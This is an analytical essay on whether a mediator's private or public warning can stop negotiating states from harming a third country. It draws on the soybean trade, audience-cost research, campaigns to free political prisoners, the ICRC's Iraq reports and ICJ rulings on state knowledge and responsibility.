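Chinese purchases of American soybeans picked up in the autumn. By mid-October China had met more than half of its target for the year (Folha de S.Paulo, *Importações de soja da China caem 7,7% em setembro*, 2026), and a month later it was close to the full amount (Good, *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*, 2026). China might keep its promise this time, and some of the predicted harm to other countries might occur too.

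How much Brazil loses depends on the baseline used. By 26 November, American exporters had sold China about 10.6 million tonnes of soybeans from the new season's crop, compared with about 3 million at the same point a year earlier, after months of tariff war. Between January and October, Brazil supplied about 88 per cent, by value, of China's soybean imports from countries other than the United States. If China's total imports are fixed and other suppliers lose sales in proportion to their shares, as in the IMF staff's method, the extra 7.6 million tonnes of American sales would reduce Brazil's sales by about 6.7 million tonnes.

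Compared with the past five years' American average of 10.1 million tonnes by late November, the increase is only 0.5 million tonnes and Brazil's loss is about 0.4 million. Even these figures may be too high, because Brazil has fewer soybeans left to sell in the autumn and can find other buyers for some of them.

So a mediator who warned the United States and China that their deal would hurt Brazil would have to explain what she was comparing the deal with. The American share of China's soybean imports fell from 41 per cent in 2016 to about 20 per cent in 2024, and Brazil gained sales when the two countries fought over tariffs. The two governments could reasonably reply that Brazil has no right to keep profiting from their dispute. The people in C's valleys, in contrast, would lose homes and fields they had before A and B started talking.

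Other countries' exporters of farm goods besides soybeans have had less to fear so far. Good (2026), in *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying*, reports that Chinese purchases of American farm goods other than soybeans were heading for a seven-year low, and that by late November American exporters had sold China no wheat from the new season. Osmonbekov (2026), in *China has quietly got Trump by the soybeans*, notes that in September the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side, but not on soybeans. By mid-November the cuts to farm tariffs had not taken effect, and China had made further farm purchases conditional on them.

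Soybeans can reach China weeks or months after a buyer orders them. Some of November's orders will probably arrive in early 2027, so the import figures for 2026 may understate what the promise costs Brazil.

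## Private and public pressure: the campaign to free twenty women prisoners

In September 2015 the US government publicly called for the release of twenty women held as political prisoners by thirteen countries. It named all of them except one, a prisoner in North Korea, and three years later 17 of the 19 named women were free. The campaign was quite different from the river talks, but it is useful evidence on whether publicity changes what a government does, because researchers interviewed American officials about it and compared its prisoners with others.

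Publicity enters the decision rule through R, the penalty A suffers if people learn that it knew about the flood. Part of R is the audience cost, which political scientists have studied since the 1990s, mostly in leaders who threaten war and then back down.

### Voters and broken threats

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

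Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would lose 6 points by going to war and 4 by conceding, so she would rather concede. If she first threatens war on television, and backing down would then lose her another 3 points with voters, she would lose 7 by conceding and would rather fight. A rival who understands this has good reason to take the threat seriously. If she had made the threat in private, she would still have preferred to concede.

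*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters behave this way, using experiments inside opinion surveys. The basic comparison is between a president who stays out of a foreign conflict and one who threatens to intervene and then stays out. The country stays out either way, so any extra disapproval of the second president is a reaction to the broken threat. If 35 per cent of people disapproved of the first and 50 per cent of the second (invented figures), the audience cost would be 15 percentage points. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

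A leader also has to consider what voters will think of a war. If voters dislike a war even more than a broken threat, the threat does little to commit the leader to fighting. Trager and a co-author pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had not compared voters' reactions to the two. They ran two large survey experiments that measured approval of the president after every outcome, including war.

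Historians and some political scientists doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, so voters could not easily tell when they had broken one. Leaders who wanted to retreat had many ways to describe it as something else, for instance by pointing to a boycott of the other side's Olympics. Voters also cared more about whether a policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to fight.

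The historian Marc Trachtenberg went further, according to Slantchev's (2012) *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*. He claimed that democratic leaders avoid commitments that could produce audience costs, that their opponents ignore such commitments anyway, and that other factors explain crises better. Slantchev replies that the first two claims fit together poorly, because it is odd for leaders to work so hard to avoid public commitments that do not constrain them. He also takes a counterexample from Trachtenberg's own evidence. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German minister Kiderlen stirred up nationalist feeling with his threats, and his government suffered heavy political damage at home when it settled for less.

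Audience costs also seldom appear in the historical record, because leaders who can see that backing down from a threat would hurt them badly will avoid doing so. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the critics' doubts about the theory but argue that case studies are much worse at detecting these costs than the critics believe.

The surveys and the histories disagree less than they seem to. A survey measures what people think after being told plainly that the president broke his word, and real leaders work hard to ensure that nobody can say so plainly. Voters also have to find out what happened, and Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs therefore require a free press, since the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a foreign policy turned out. In Slantchev's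 (2006) model, from *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, citizens learn about a policy from the opposition, which has its own motives, and from media that may be inaccurate or biased. Crisman-Cox and a co-author (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimated each country's audience costs from its behaviour in real disputes and also found that a free press made a difference.

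So the same leak may be much more dangerous to A than to B. If only A has a free press, the mediator's warning gives A a reason to worry about its voters but gives B very little reason to worry.

### Harm to foreigners

None of this research is about harm to people outside the talks. A leader who floods C has not broken a promise to anyone at home. If Snyder and Borghard are right that voters judge the policy more than the leader's consistency, the reaction at home depends mainly on whether A's voters object to flooding C. Voters who wanted the farmland may not care that a mediator showed their minister a map on 3 March.

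No published survey experiment seems to have tested whether voters punish a leader more heavily for harming foreigners if the leader had been privately warned. Such an experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could give each respondent one of three stories, in which the treaty harms nobody, floods a neighbour unexpectedly, or floods a neighbour after a mediator told the government that it would. Suppose 30, 40 and 46 per cent of people disapproved of the government in the three stories. The flood itself would then have raised disapproval by 10 points and the warning by another 6. Only those 6 points would belong in R, which is the extra penalty for having known. Until someone runs this experiment, the size of the voters' part of R is a guess, and it could be close to zero.

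Audiences abroad may care more, since some of them live in C. The American campaign seemed to rely on that kind of pressure.

### Seventeen women freed

Myrick and Weinstein studied the #Freethe20 campaign in *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*. It began as a way to draw attention to women activists whom China had recently arrested, shortly before a UN meeting marking twenty years since the 1995 women's conference in Beijing. Officials then widened it to other countries. The final list included an investigative journalist in Azerbaijan, a Ukrainian pilot in a Russian prison, three members of an Ethiopian opposition party and a Venezuelan judge.

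The release of 17 women proves little by itself about the campaign's effect, because governments often free political prisoners eventually. Myrick and Weinstein therefore used two comparison groups. The first was women whom the State Department had considered for the campaign but left out. The counts below come from Myrick and Weinstein's appendix.

| | Featured in the campaign | Considered but left out |
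|---|---|---|
| Women on the list | 20 | 21 |
| Unnamed | 1 | 0 |
| Already free when the campaign began | 0 | 7 |
| Remaining | 19 | 14 |
| Free three years later | 17 (89%) | 4 (29%) |

If chance alone had decided which 21 of these 33 women went free, the featured group would have done this well only about once in 2,000 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the certainty because the cases were not independent. For example, one decision in Addis Ababa could have freed all three Ethiopians.

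A bigger worry is that officials may have picked women who were likely to get out anyway. Myrick and Weinstein checked for this. The countries in the campaign were about as autocratic as those on the longer list and, if anything, slightly more powerful, since they included China and Russia. Both lists mixed famous prisoners with obscure ones, and one official said that officials had not just gone after "low-hanging fruit".

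But officials did consider relations with each country. Myrick and Weinstein think officials probably left out two women in Bahrain because the American military relies on the country. Egypt also matters to Washington, but the officials who wanted to include Sanaa Seif, a student activist there, overcame the resistance. A government that Washington is reluctant to criticise may be easier or harder to persuade, so it is hard to know which way this selection biases the comparison.

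The evidence that featuring a woman helped to free her looks weaker when women held in the same country are compared. Five countries were holding both a featured woman and one whom the State Department had left out. In Egypt and Russia both kinds of prisoner went free, and in Eritrea neither did. The featured woman did better only in Syria and Uzbekistan. Much of the gap between 89 and 29 per cent could therefore come from differences between countries.

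The second comparison group avoids this problem because it consists of other women imprisoned at the same time in the countries the campaign targeted. Myrick and Weinstein found them in Urgent Actions, the appeals that the human rights organisation Amnesty International sends to its supporters, and counted only those whom a government had held for more than two months. The featured women did better than this group too. Amnesty had already publicised these other women's cases, so the result cannot come simply from comparing publicised prisoners with unpublicised ones. It must reflect something about the American campaign or the women Washington chose.

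### Publicity inside the American government

A public campaign could free prisoners by damaging the reputation of the government that holds them, or by prompting other governments and organisations to join in. Myrick and Weinstein found little evidence of either mechanism in media coverage or in detailed interviews with American officials.

They concluded that the publicity mainly affected the American government. An embassy that wants a country's help against terrorism, or its permission to use an airbase, has reasons not to raise a political prisoner's case. Human rights officials want to raise it, but neither side can overrule the other, so nothing happens. The human rights officials broke this deadlock by publicizing the women's cases. American diplomats then pressed for the releases privately and offered specific inducements.

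Naming the women publicly may have made it more embarrassing for American officials to let the matter drop, which is a little like the commitment in Fearon's model. Any audience cost would have fallen on Washington, the government applying the pressure.

The evidence for this account is good but one-sided. American officials know what ended the deadlock in Washington but much less about why a minister in Baku or Hanoi signed a release, and a minister who gave in from embarrassment would be unlikely to tell them. The lack of evidence for reputational costs is therefore less informative than the evidence for what happened inside the American government.

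If the account is right, the campaign is weak evidence that a mediator could protect C simply by publishing the flood map. The women were freed after a powerful state had offered something for them, and a mediator who only warns has nothing to offer. Publication might still help indirectly. Suppose a large donor country pays for A's irrigation works. Its development ministry worries about C, while its foreign ministry wants the treaty signed. A newspaper story about the flood could bring the question to an official senior enough to settle it, and the donor could then quietly offer to pay for a holding basin.

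### Political prisoners in China

China was holding three of the twenty women. One was Liu Xia, a poet under house arrest and the wife of Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody in 2017. All three women were free within three years, but the effects of publicity were more mixed in a much larger study of Chinese prisoners.

In *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners*, Gruffydd-Jones (2021) used an American government commission's database of people China has detained for exercising their human rights. He counted a case as publicised if it appeared in the *New York Times*, in an Amnesty Urgent Action or in the State Department's annual human rights report. He compared publicised prisoners with others of the same sex, province and type of case.

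| | Before sentencing | After sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | about 1,870, since 2008 | 789, since 1994 |
| Released early, all cases | 11% | 29% |
| Effect of publicity | 70% more likely, or 7.4 percentage points | none detected |

When he matched each publicised detainee with the most similar detainees he could find, the effect before sentencing was larger, roughly 11 to 17 points.

Journalists and campaigners may choose cases that are easier to win. To check this, Gruffydd-Jones looked at prisoners publicised by Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a small Washington group that chooses cases on similar grounds to Amnesty. Between 2008 and 2017 the *New York Times* mentioned the group 13 times and Amnesty 1,410 times. Detainees publicised by the small group were no more likely to be released before trial. This suggests that Amnesty's reach, rather than its choice of cases, improved detainees'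 chances of release, although the two organisations do not choose cases in exactly the same way.

Releases before sentencing also rose by about half in the four weeks on either side of high-level meetings between the United States and China. Journalists write a lot about human rights around these meetings, but diplomats also raise prisoners' names in private, so either could explain the increase. Gruffydd-Jones could not observe private diplomacy, and he thinks American diplomats have almost certainly also privately raised the cases that appear in the State Department's reports.

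He argues that sentencing makes a difference because local police detain many people whom the central government hardly cares about, and it loses little by releasing them when foreigners complain. By the time of sentencing, most of these detainees have gone home, and those who remain are people the government is determined to hold. He contrasts two Tibetan writers whose cases Amnesty had publicised. Tagyal, who had criticised the response to an earthquake, was out on bail within three months of his arrest. Shokjang, who had protested against Chinese security forces in Tibet, served his full three years.

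Detainees who received publicity and still went to trial got sentences more than 1.5 years longer. Gruffydd-Jones thinks this happened because publicity had already freed the minor offenders. If publicity frees some people who would have got two years, the average sentence among those still tried goes up even if judges are no harsher.

That can explain only part of the increase, however. Even on his largest estimate, publicity freed about 17 in every 100 detainees. For their release to raise the average sentence by 1.5 years, they would have had to be facing sentences more than six years shorter than average. Reporters and campaigners probably also pick more serious cases. The data cannot rule out that some courts punished people for the attention they received.

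For the river talks, this suggests that publicity can remove a clause that A regards as a minor convenience but will have little effect on one that A badly wants. Publicity works better before a court passes sentence, but on Gruffydd-Jones's account this is mostly because the sentence reveals how much the government already wanted to hold the prisoner. Similarly, warning A before it signs the treaty would not make it want the farmland any less, but timing still matters because amending a draft is easier than reopening a treaty.

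### Public criticism and defiance

From 2008 onwards, sentenced prisoners who received publicity were less likely to get out early, so publicity may even have kept some of them in jail for longer. Gruffydd-Jones traced the change to prisoners whom only the State Department had mentioned. They were more likely than others to get out early in the 1990s, but clearly less likely to by the 2010s. Publicity had no effect in either period for prisoners whom only Amnesty or the *New York Times* had mentioned.

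He suggests that China became strong enough to resist American pressure and wanted to show it. The records improved over the same years, which makes comparisons across time less reliable, but better records should have changed the results for Amnesty's prisoners too. The State Department may also have begun to list harder cases.

Foreign pressure has met defiance in other cases too. In the 1990s, American threats of economic sanctions made China less likely to release prisoners or sign human rights agreements, according to research by Drury and Li that Gruffydd-Jones cites. He also describes the case of Akmal Shaikh, a British man whom a Chinese court sentenced to death for smuggling heroin. The legal scholar Jerome Cohen argued that British protests turned an ordinary criminal case into a test of China's resistance to foreigners, and that the court therefore refused Shaikh a psychiatric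 examination. Iranian officials have reportedly asked to keep talks about a detainee secret because a public outcry would make it harder to release him.

Gruffydd-Jones checked whether the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, or any other Chinese news outlet had reported each case, and found that coverage made no difference to releases. This counts against the usual explanation for defying foreign pressure, which is that leaders cannot risk looking weak at home. If that were the reason, China should have been most stubborn about prisoners whose cases its own public had heard of. He thinks the defiance was probably aimed at the United States.

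The annual reports and the 2015 campaign both came from the American government, yet the three Chinese women in the campaign were released. With only three cases, that could easily be luck. But the campaign led to private talks and offers, whereas a line in a long annual report may irritate Beijing without anyone following it up. If that explains the difference, the worst approach is criticism without talks or offers.

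### The cost of being seen to give way

The decision rule needs one more term to cover defiance. Let f be what A loses if others see it give way under pressure. In the debate about threats, Slantchev notes that Fearon's original model leaves out the possibility that a public threat increases what the opponent loses by conceding, and that Shuhei Kurizaki later analysed this case.

After a private warning, A keeps the clause if g > w·c + p·R, as before. If the mediator publishes the warning during the talks, everybody knows that A knew, so p is 1, but A also loses f by dropping the clause. It keeps the clause if

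g + f > w·c + R

Publishing puts more pressure on A than a private warning only if (1 − p)·R is greater than f. In the table, g is 10 and R is a fairly mild penalty of 10. The first number in each cell is the felt cost of keeping the clause, and the second is what A would lose by dropping it.

| | Private, leak unlikely (p = 0.2) | Private, leak likely (p = 0.9) | Public, f = 2 | Public, f = 10 |
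|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cares little (w·c = 3) | 5 against 10: survives | 12 against 10: falls | 13 against 12: falls | 13 against 20: survives |
| A cares more (w·c = 9) | 11 against 10: falls | 18 against 10: falls | 19 against 12: falls | 19 against 20: survives |

In the last column, even the more caring government keeps a clause that it would have dropped if approached privately. A state that has told its newspapers it will not be lectured by foreigners is probably in this position.

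A drops the clause in both the second and third columns, but by a slightly wider margin in the second, where it fears exposure and can still change the draft without anyone knowing it was pressured. This assumes that a leak after A has dropped the clause would not embarrass it. That seems reasonable, since a government can usually present a change it has already made as its own idea, as Gorbachev did with the last missiles in Asia.

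A mediator could try to produce the second column by telling A that she will publish the map if the clause stays in. That would be using leverage, and it would probably work once. Governments confide in mediators because they expect them to keep quiet, so A would have good reason to exclude her from its next negotiation. She does better if the possible audience exists without her, for instance because A's parliament will hold hearings on the treaty or engineers in C have begun their own survey. She can then truthfully mention that audience as something A should consider.

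Without such an audience, the p·R term disappears, and a private warning depends on A caring about C or on a remedy that demands little of A. An audience also needs some way to impose a penalty. In laboratory experiments, bargainers were no more generous when the person they were short-changing could read their messages. News of the Shah's secret war did him little harm when it came out months later.

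A message can affect a government even when it is delivered privately. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* discusses a case in which Germany privately stated its position to Russia in noncommittal language. German leaders had not staked their reputation at home, so theories that depend on such stakes cannot easily explain why anyone would learn from what they said.

Even in confidential talks, a mediator who warns A and B together lets each see whether the other gives way. If the Chinese government cared mostly about how it looked to Washington, A may care more about how it looks to B than about how it looks in its own newspapers. The mediator could reduce that part of f by asking both states to change the clause at the same moment, or by putting the amendment in her own draft so that neither has to propose it.

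## Whether a confidential warning protects or exposes a state: Red Cross reports on Iraq and the Srebrenica judgment

From April 2003 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners in wars, privately warned American and British commanders in Iraq that their forces were mistreating prisoners. Some camps improved, but not all. In May 2004 somebody leaked the ICRC's summary of its warnings, and the two governments had to explain what they had known.

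These warnings concerned harm to people who had no say, and they are unusually well documented. But they were not about a negotiated deal, and the two governments were allies rather than rivals. The legal effects of knowing about such harm are easier to see in cases before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states.

### Five warnings in 2003

The ICRC's *Report of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2004) is based on 29 visits to 14 places of detention between March and November 2003. It records these warnings, among others:

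| 2003 | Recipient | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Political adviser to the British commander, in Doha | Interrogation methods at Umm Qasr, in the south | Interrogators immediately stopped using hoods and plastic handcuffs systematically |
| May | US Central Command, in Doha | More than 200 allegations about capture and interrogation | Foreign prisoners no longer had to wear wristbands marked "terrorist" |
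| Early July | Coalition forces | About 50 allegations about the military intelligence section of Camp Cropper, at Baghdad airport | The section closed, and ill-treatment of its prisoners fell sharply or stopped |
| Mid-October | Military intelligence officer at Abu Ghraib prison | Prisoners kept naked in dark, empty cells | He replied that this was "part of the process" |
| 30 October | Detaining authorities | More than 100 "high value" prisoners at the airport in solitary confinement for nearly 23 hours a day | No recorded change |

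Other problems only partly improved. From March the ICRC repeatedly complained that families could not find out where their relatives were, and in August it raised this at the highest level of the coalition. The system for informing families got better, but hundreds still waited weeks or months for news. After mortar fire killed at least five prisoners at Abu Ghraib in August, the guards let prisoners put sandbags around their tents, but by late October some tents still had none.

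The ICRC also repeatedly recommended that guards handle riots without live ammunition. At Camp Cropper in July, the commander calmed a violent demonstration by calling in riot police, waiting, and talking to the prisoners' representatives. At Abu Ghraib in November, guards shot and killed four prisoners during a riot.

The warning about Camp Cropper is the most encouraging. Interrogations there continued until the end of the year without the earlier mistreatment, so the coalition could protect the prisoners while giving up little, much as A could build a holding basin. At Abu Ghraib, interrogators used the mistreatment to get information, giving prisoners clothes, bedding and light in exchange for cooperation, so stopping would have meant giving up a method they thought they needed.

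This evidence comes mostly from the ICRC, which has a reason to believe that its visits work and had no unvisited camps for comparison. At Umm Qasr, brutal treatment reportedly ended when an American military police brigade took over about a week after the warning, so the change of guards may partly explain the improvement. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same brigade was later responsible for guarding Abu Ghraib.

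### A soldier, photographs and a leak

The Pentagon began investigating Abu Ghraib only after a low-ranking soldier came forward in January 2004, long after the ICRC's first complaints, according to an Associated Press story on Fox News (2015). That month, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, raised his concerns about detention with senior officials in Washington, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, according to The Washington Times (2004).

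In February, the ICRC gave its written summary to Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, and Ricardo Sanchez, the American commander. Photographs of the abuse appeared in the media at the end of April, and *The Wall Street Journal* published long excerpts from the summary on 7 May. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, took responsibility and apologised, according to the NZ Herald.

Several official inquiries reported in 2004. The Independent Panel To Review DoD Detention Operations (2004) met ICRC representatives. Another inquiry had reported in March, before the photographs were published, so the soldier's information led to at least one serious inquiry without publicity.

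The photographs and the leak came so close together that nobody can separate their effects on what followed. The photographs showed what guards had done, and the leaked summary added evidence that the ICRC had told their superiors. The Irish Times' *Abuse of Iraqi prisoners 'systematic'* reported that President Bush had called the abuse "the wrongdoing of a few". That claim was much harder to maintain once people could read that the ICRC had suspected the coalition of tolerating the abuse as a practice.

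Senior officials still had some deniability because most of the warnings had gone to officers in Iraq and Qatar. As late as 18 May, the ICRC's Washington office faxed the State Department about how far Kellenberger had discussed the specifics of Abu Ghraib on his visit (ICRC, 2004). A minister can admit that his government received a warning and still say that nobody showed it to him. The same could happen with the flood map if A's delegation kept it to itself.

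### Whether the ICRC should have kept quiet

Kellenberger said he was "profoundly disturbed" by the leak, in a statement the ICRC (2004) released the same day. His director of operations, Pierre Krähenbühl, explained why in the ICRC's *Iraq* (2004). Governments let delegates into prisons because the delegates keep their findings confidential. In 2003 they visited 469,648 detainees in 1,923 places in about 80 countries. The delegates also insist on private interviews and repeat visits, which many governments would presumably refuse if the ICRC published what it heard.

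Krähenbühl also said the visits made a difference, and that the ICRC might have taken other measures if it had thought otherwise. What happened at Camp Cropper supports his claim about the visits. Without access, the delegates would not have seen the naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

Some journalists were not persuaded. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described heated exchanges when two ICRC delegates invited reporters to discuss confidentiality. An article archived by the Global Policy Forum criticised the organisation for staying silent for a week while more and more pictures appeared. The critics' best argument is that publishing in October might have spared some prisoners months of abuse. The delegates saw the abuse in the middle of that month, and the Pentagon's investigation began about three months later, prompted by someone else.

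Confidentiality also helped the American government avoid answering questions. The U.S. State Department's *ICRC Access to Detainees* (2004), a set of prepared answers dated 6 May, acknowledged that the ICRC had made recommendations and claimed that "we have acted on some of them". If asked what the recommendations were, officials were to reply that the ICRC's communications with governments are confidential. A and B could give the same answer if asked about a flood warning.

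The two arguments are hard to weigh because the harm from silence was visible at Abu Ghraib, while the benefits of access are spread over 80 countries and mostly secret. The ICRC did not choose the leak, so it is weak evidence of how governments would treat an organisation that published deliberately. But the case for silence is weaker for a mediator who does not need to be let back in, or once private warnings have clearly failed.

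### Mines in the Corfu Channel

A government that denies knowing about a harm may be held legally responsible even if nobody can find evidence that it was warned. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain took Albania to court, and Albania said it had known nothing about the mines.

In the ICJ's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the judges could not establish who had laid the mines. Britain suspected that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help, but could not prove it. The judges refused to assume that a state knows about everything that happens in its waters. But because Albania controlled the coast, Britain could hardly be expected to produce direct proof. The judges therefore let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt.

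There was a good deal of such evidence. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired on British ships there in May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. To test whether lookouts could have missed this, experts sent out a small, blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night. People on shore heard it from 1,800 metres away and saw it at 570. When the British navy found the minefield in November, Albania protested about the navy's presence but not about the mines.

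The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and therefore had a duty to tell shipping in general about it and to warn the approaching British ships. Even if somebody had laid the mines only the night before, Albania had time to warn the ships, since a lookout had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania did nothing, so it owed Britain compensation.

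A state's denial can therefore fail even if no letter leaks and the mediator stays silent. If A's engineers designed the embankments and measured the river, a court might well infer that A knew where the water would go. A private warning would make A's knowledge easier to prove, but C might be able to prove it without one.

The judgment also establishes that a state must warn the people in danger, and Albania was at fault because it failed to do so. If a mediator tells only A and B about the flood, both may then be legally obliged to tell C.

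### Helping another state to do wrong

Other rules apply when a state assists with someone else's act. Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if the aiding state knew the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful if the aiding state had committed it.

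Suppose B alone plans to build an embankment that will unlawfully flood C, and A supplies the stone as part of the border deal. If A thinks the stone is for a road, it is probably not responsible under Article 16. If the mediator has shown A the plans and the flood map, A knows the circumstances. The warning could therefore make supplying the stone unlawful assistance.

Knowledge may not be enough, though. According to a summary by the Nuhanovic Foundation, a group concerned with reparation for war victims, the official commentary also requires the assisting state to intend its help to be used for the wrongful act. A could argue that it wanted only to sell stone. Lawyers disagree about how much knowledge or intention is necessary. Moynihan (2016) examines this problem, using examples such as states that let the forces invading Iraq in 2003 cross their territory or airspace, and states that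 helped the American programme of seizing and questioning terrorism suspects.

If a rule requires actual knowledge, a government benefits from avoiding the facts. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) would remove much of that benefit by treating a state that "should have known" the circumstances as if it knew them, so A would gain little by refusing the mediator's briefing. This standard is a proposal and is not in the text of Article 16.

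### Bildt's visit to Belgrade

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Muslims. Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, had supplied these forces with money and military support for years. When Bosnia sued Serbia, the judges had to decide what the government in Belgrade had known. They reached different conclusions on two charges because each required a different degree of knowledge.

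| | Complicity in genocide | Failure to prevent genocide |
|---|---|---|
| What the state did | Gave help | Did not do what it could |
| What it had to know | That genocide was about to happen or under way | That there was a serious risk; "should have known" is enough |
| Finding | Not responsible | Responsible |

On complicity, the ICJ (2007) found that the Bosnian Serb leaders had decided to kill the men of Srebrenica only shortly before the killings, most of which took place between 13 and 16 July. Nobody had conclusively shown that they told Belgrade of the decision. The judges therefore could not find that Belgrade had helped with full knowledge of the planned killings.

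A state's duty to prevent genocide begins as soon as it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use whatever means it reasonably has to deter the people planning genocide. How much it must do depends partly on its influence over them, and Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government did.

Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, visited the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in Belgrade on 14 July. Bildt expressed serious concern and pressed Milošević to arrange immediate access for the UN refugee agency and to let the ICRC register the prisoners. The judges cited a UN report of this visit as one of the documents that clearly suggested Belgrade was aware of the danger.

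The judges thought Belgrade could hardly have missed the risk once the Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy the Srebrenica enclave. That decision came before Bildt arrived, so the judges did not treat his visit as the start of Belgrade's duty. The ICJ had also publicly ordered Yugoslavia in 1993 to ensure that forces under its influence did not commit genocide. Bildt's visit supported the judges' conclusion, but they could probably have reached it without the visit.

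Even so, the judgment does not record Bildt using the word "genocide" or predicting a massacre. His worried request for access was enough to become evidence against the government that heard it. A mediator in the river talks could similarly create evidence just by asking who will look after the people in C's valleys.

The judges also considered a remark that Milošević reportedly made a few months later, during the talks that ended the war. The American general Wesley Clark testified that when he asked Milošević how he could have allowed the killings, Milošević answered, apparently as an excuse, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me," referring to the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić. Milošević denied saying it, but the ICJ relied on his warning to Mladić as a sign that he knew of the danger, and this helped to prove Belgrade's knowledge.

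The legal penalty was modest. The judges called on Serbia to hand over Mladić and other suspects but refused Bosnia's request for reparations, according to UN News' *UN World Court acquits Serbia of genocide in Bosnia* (2007). Nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted the massacre by trying. Serbia was still responsible, because a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide when it manifestly fails to use the means it has, whether or not they would have worked.

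The judges limited their reasoning to genocide and declined to set a general rule for duties to prevent harm. They also held that a state could breach the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide took place. That may have changed with the ICJ's judgment against Myanmar in November 2026. According to Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, the judges now accept that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If so, a state that ignores a warning could be responsible even if no genocide occurs.

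### Harm that a state should have foreseen

Few deals between rivals risk genocide. The rules on environmental damage across borders are closer to the river example, and the ICJ explained them in an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. A state must take care to prevent significant harm to other countries' environments, and it must take more care when the harm is more likely or more serious.

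In the river talks, A would have to do at least four things:

- look for the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, so it could not simply wait for somebody to bring a map;
- assess the environmental effects of the embankments before building them;
- take seriously any plausible sign of danger, even if the science is uncertain;
- notify and consult C, if this is necessary to work out how to prevent the damage.

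Whether a significant risk exists is an objective question, so it does not matter that A's ministers sincerely thought the embankments were harmless. Wilful ignorance is therefore a poor defence, and a minister who refuses the briefing has also ignored a plausible sign of danger.

The judges allowed that a state may not be at fault for failing to prevent damage if it lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it. The mediator's map could make a large legal difference here. If A is a poor country with no flood engineers, it might truthfully say that it had no means of finding out about the flood. It can no longer say so once it has the map, although it might still lack the money to act.

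The advisory opinion is about climate change and, unlike a judgment, does not bind states. But much of its reasoning should apply to a flood, because the judges drew on earlier rulings about rivers and factories and traced the general duty partly to the Corfu Channel case.

### Whether A could get away with a denial

Suppose A keeps the clause, C floods, and A publicly says it didn't know this could happen. Whether A can sustain that denial depends first on who else has a record of the warning.

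A and B each have a copy, and the mediator will have notes. Governments also spread such documents further than anyone intends. In March 2004 State Department officials were emailing each other the ICRC's report on Iraq, and the department later released the emails with parts blacked out (Santos and Cassidy, 2004, in *ICRC Report on Detainees in Iraq*). The record of Bildt's private visit appeared in a UN report. Clark repeated a private conversation under oath eight years after it took place. In all three cases, someone other than whoever gave the warning disclosed the private exchange.

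C might not be able to use every record in court. The ICRC has unusually strong protection. In 1999 judges at the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to let a former ICRC interpreter testify, holding that international law entitled the organisation to keep its information confidential. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, has a similar rule. The ICRC can waive this privilege, which does not cover information it has already made public. Prosecutors can also use the same facts if another source learned them independently. For example, an interrogator's own notes about a cell at Abu Ghraib could be evidence even if the ICRC's letter about the same cell could not.

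Peace mediators do not seem to have an equivalent general privilege. Many countries keep what people say in mediation out of later lawsuits, but legislators wrote those rules mainly for commercial and family disputes. A, B and the mediator can promise each other secrecy, but their promise does not bind C. If the mediator works for the UN, the UN can refuse to open its archives, but it can also decide to publish.

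The ICJ can ask a government for a document, but if the government refuses, the judges can only note the refusal. A may therefore be able to keep its copy of the map hidden. It would have more trouble explaining away its own surveys and the shape of the valley, and that kind of evidence was enough for the judges in the Corfu Channel case.

C may find it harder to get a hearing at all. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, either for that case or in advance. Britain and Albania signed a special agreement after the UN Security Council recommended taking their dispute to the ICJ. Bosnia relied on a clause in the Genocide Convention, and the judges had to confirm that they could hear the case before deciding it (ICJ's *The Court affirms that it has jurisdiction to deal with the case*, 2007). If A has never accepted the ICJ's authority over environmental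 disputes, there may be no court that can hear C's case, even if it is convincing.

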